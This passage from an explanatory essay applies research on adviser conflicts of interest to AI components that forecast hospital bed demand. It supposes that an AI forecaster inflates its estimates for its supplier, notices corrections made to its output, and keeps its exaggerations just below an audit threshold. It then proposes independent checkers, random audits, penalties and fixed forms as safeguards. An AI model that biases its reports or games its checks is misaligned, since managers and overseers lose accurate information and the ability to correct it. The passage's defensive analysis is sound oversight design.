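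Later experiments partly support this result. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers separately studied two ways that disclosure leads advisers to give more biased advice, strategic exaggeration and moral licensing. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy had advisers tell clients about the value of jars of coins when the advisers had an interest in making one jar seem more valuable. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

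Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results disagree. Some experiments suggest that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harm, but Cain and Banker argue that these results often come from experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A manager would rarely be able to tell so clearly, since a forecaster's inflated estimate looks just like an honest one.

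It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI components. The manager is human, so she may well discount a component's reports too little. A language model may feel nothing like moral licence, but it could still exaggerate strategically if it learns, or reads in its prompt, that she expects a bias. The auditor can test for this by telling the component in half of the cases that the manager knows about its objective, and comparing its reports in those cases with the rest.

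A human adviser who discloses a conflict knows about the disclosure, but the hospital can warn the manager about a software component's bias without informing the component. It can also have an ordinary program subtract the estimated bias before she sees the forecast, so that the correction doesn't depend on how strongly she reacts to a warning. She should still be able to see both the original and corrected forecasts. But if the component keeps learning from her decisions, it may detect the correction without anyone disclosing it.

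### Checking the component independently

Another option is to have a checker with no stake in the decision repeat the component's work. The checker needs the original request and the admissions data, because the earlier tests of review suggest that reading the finished report is not enough. It should write down its own forecast before it sees the forecaster's, and it should run on a different model, since a copy of the forecaster might repeat the same mistakes. A second forecast from the same data is better evidence of bias than one week's outcome, because both forecasts face the same uncertainty about demand.

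The benefit of occasional checks depends on whether the component or its supplier responds to them. If the forecaster never changes, checking one week in five and correcting the error cuts the manager's loss by only a fifth, from 0.0144 to about 0.0115. If the supplier responds to penalties, the same checks can also deter exaggeration in the other weeks. For example, if the supplier earns an extra $2,000 in bed rentals from each inflated forecast and one week in five is checked at random, a reliable check and a penalty above $10,000 would make exaggeration unprofitable. The hospital would have to write the penalty into the contract, and should apply it only to differences too large to result from ordinary forecasting error.

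Checks can also focus on cases where the answer would change the decision. If the hospital already has staff for 60 beds, the difference between forecasts of 52 and 55 hardly matters, while a forecast of 75 justifies a second opinion. Some checks should remain random, because a component that learned the threshold could keep its exaggerated forecasts just below it.

### Limiting a component to checkable facts

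The hospital can also give a biased component less to decide. The forecaster could supply recent admissions, infection rates and expected discharges, each with a source, and an ordinary program could calculate the forecast. The forecaster would then have no estimate to inflate, and a false figure would be easy to detect.

The component could still choose which facts to send. A fixed form reduces this risk by requiring the same items every week, including the number of free beds at neighbouring hospitals. If the component leaves one out, the manager sees an empty field. The form can't cover everything, so it needs a space for unusual information. Someone should check that space most carefully, because the component chooses what goes in it.

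A fixed calculation lacks the component's judgement. For example, it might not recognise that a new flu strain affects children more than adults. In the simplified example, the forecaster knows demand exactly but adds 12 beds. The forecaster's estimate is more useful if the manager can correct that bias. If she can't, the fixed calculation is better whenever its typical error is below 12 beds. The hospital can compare the accuracy of the two on past weeks before it gives up the forecaster's estimate.

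A program can limit the report writer in a similar way, by putting the number of beds, the range, the cost and the effect on operations on a fixed page. The report writer would still explain terms and answer the manager's questions, but it could no longer leave out the warning about operations. If its explanations still push her towards what she usually accepts, the hospital can send her the page without them.
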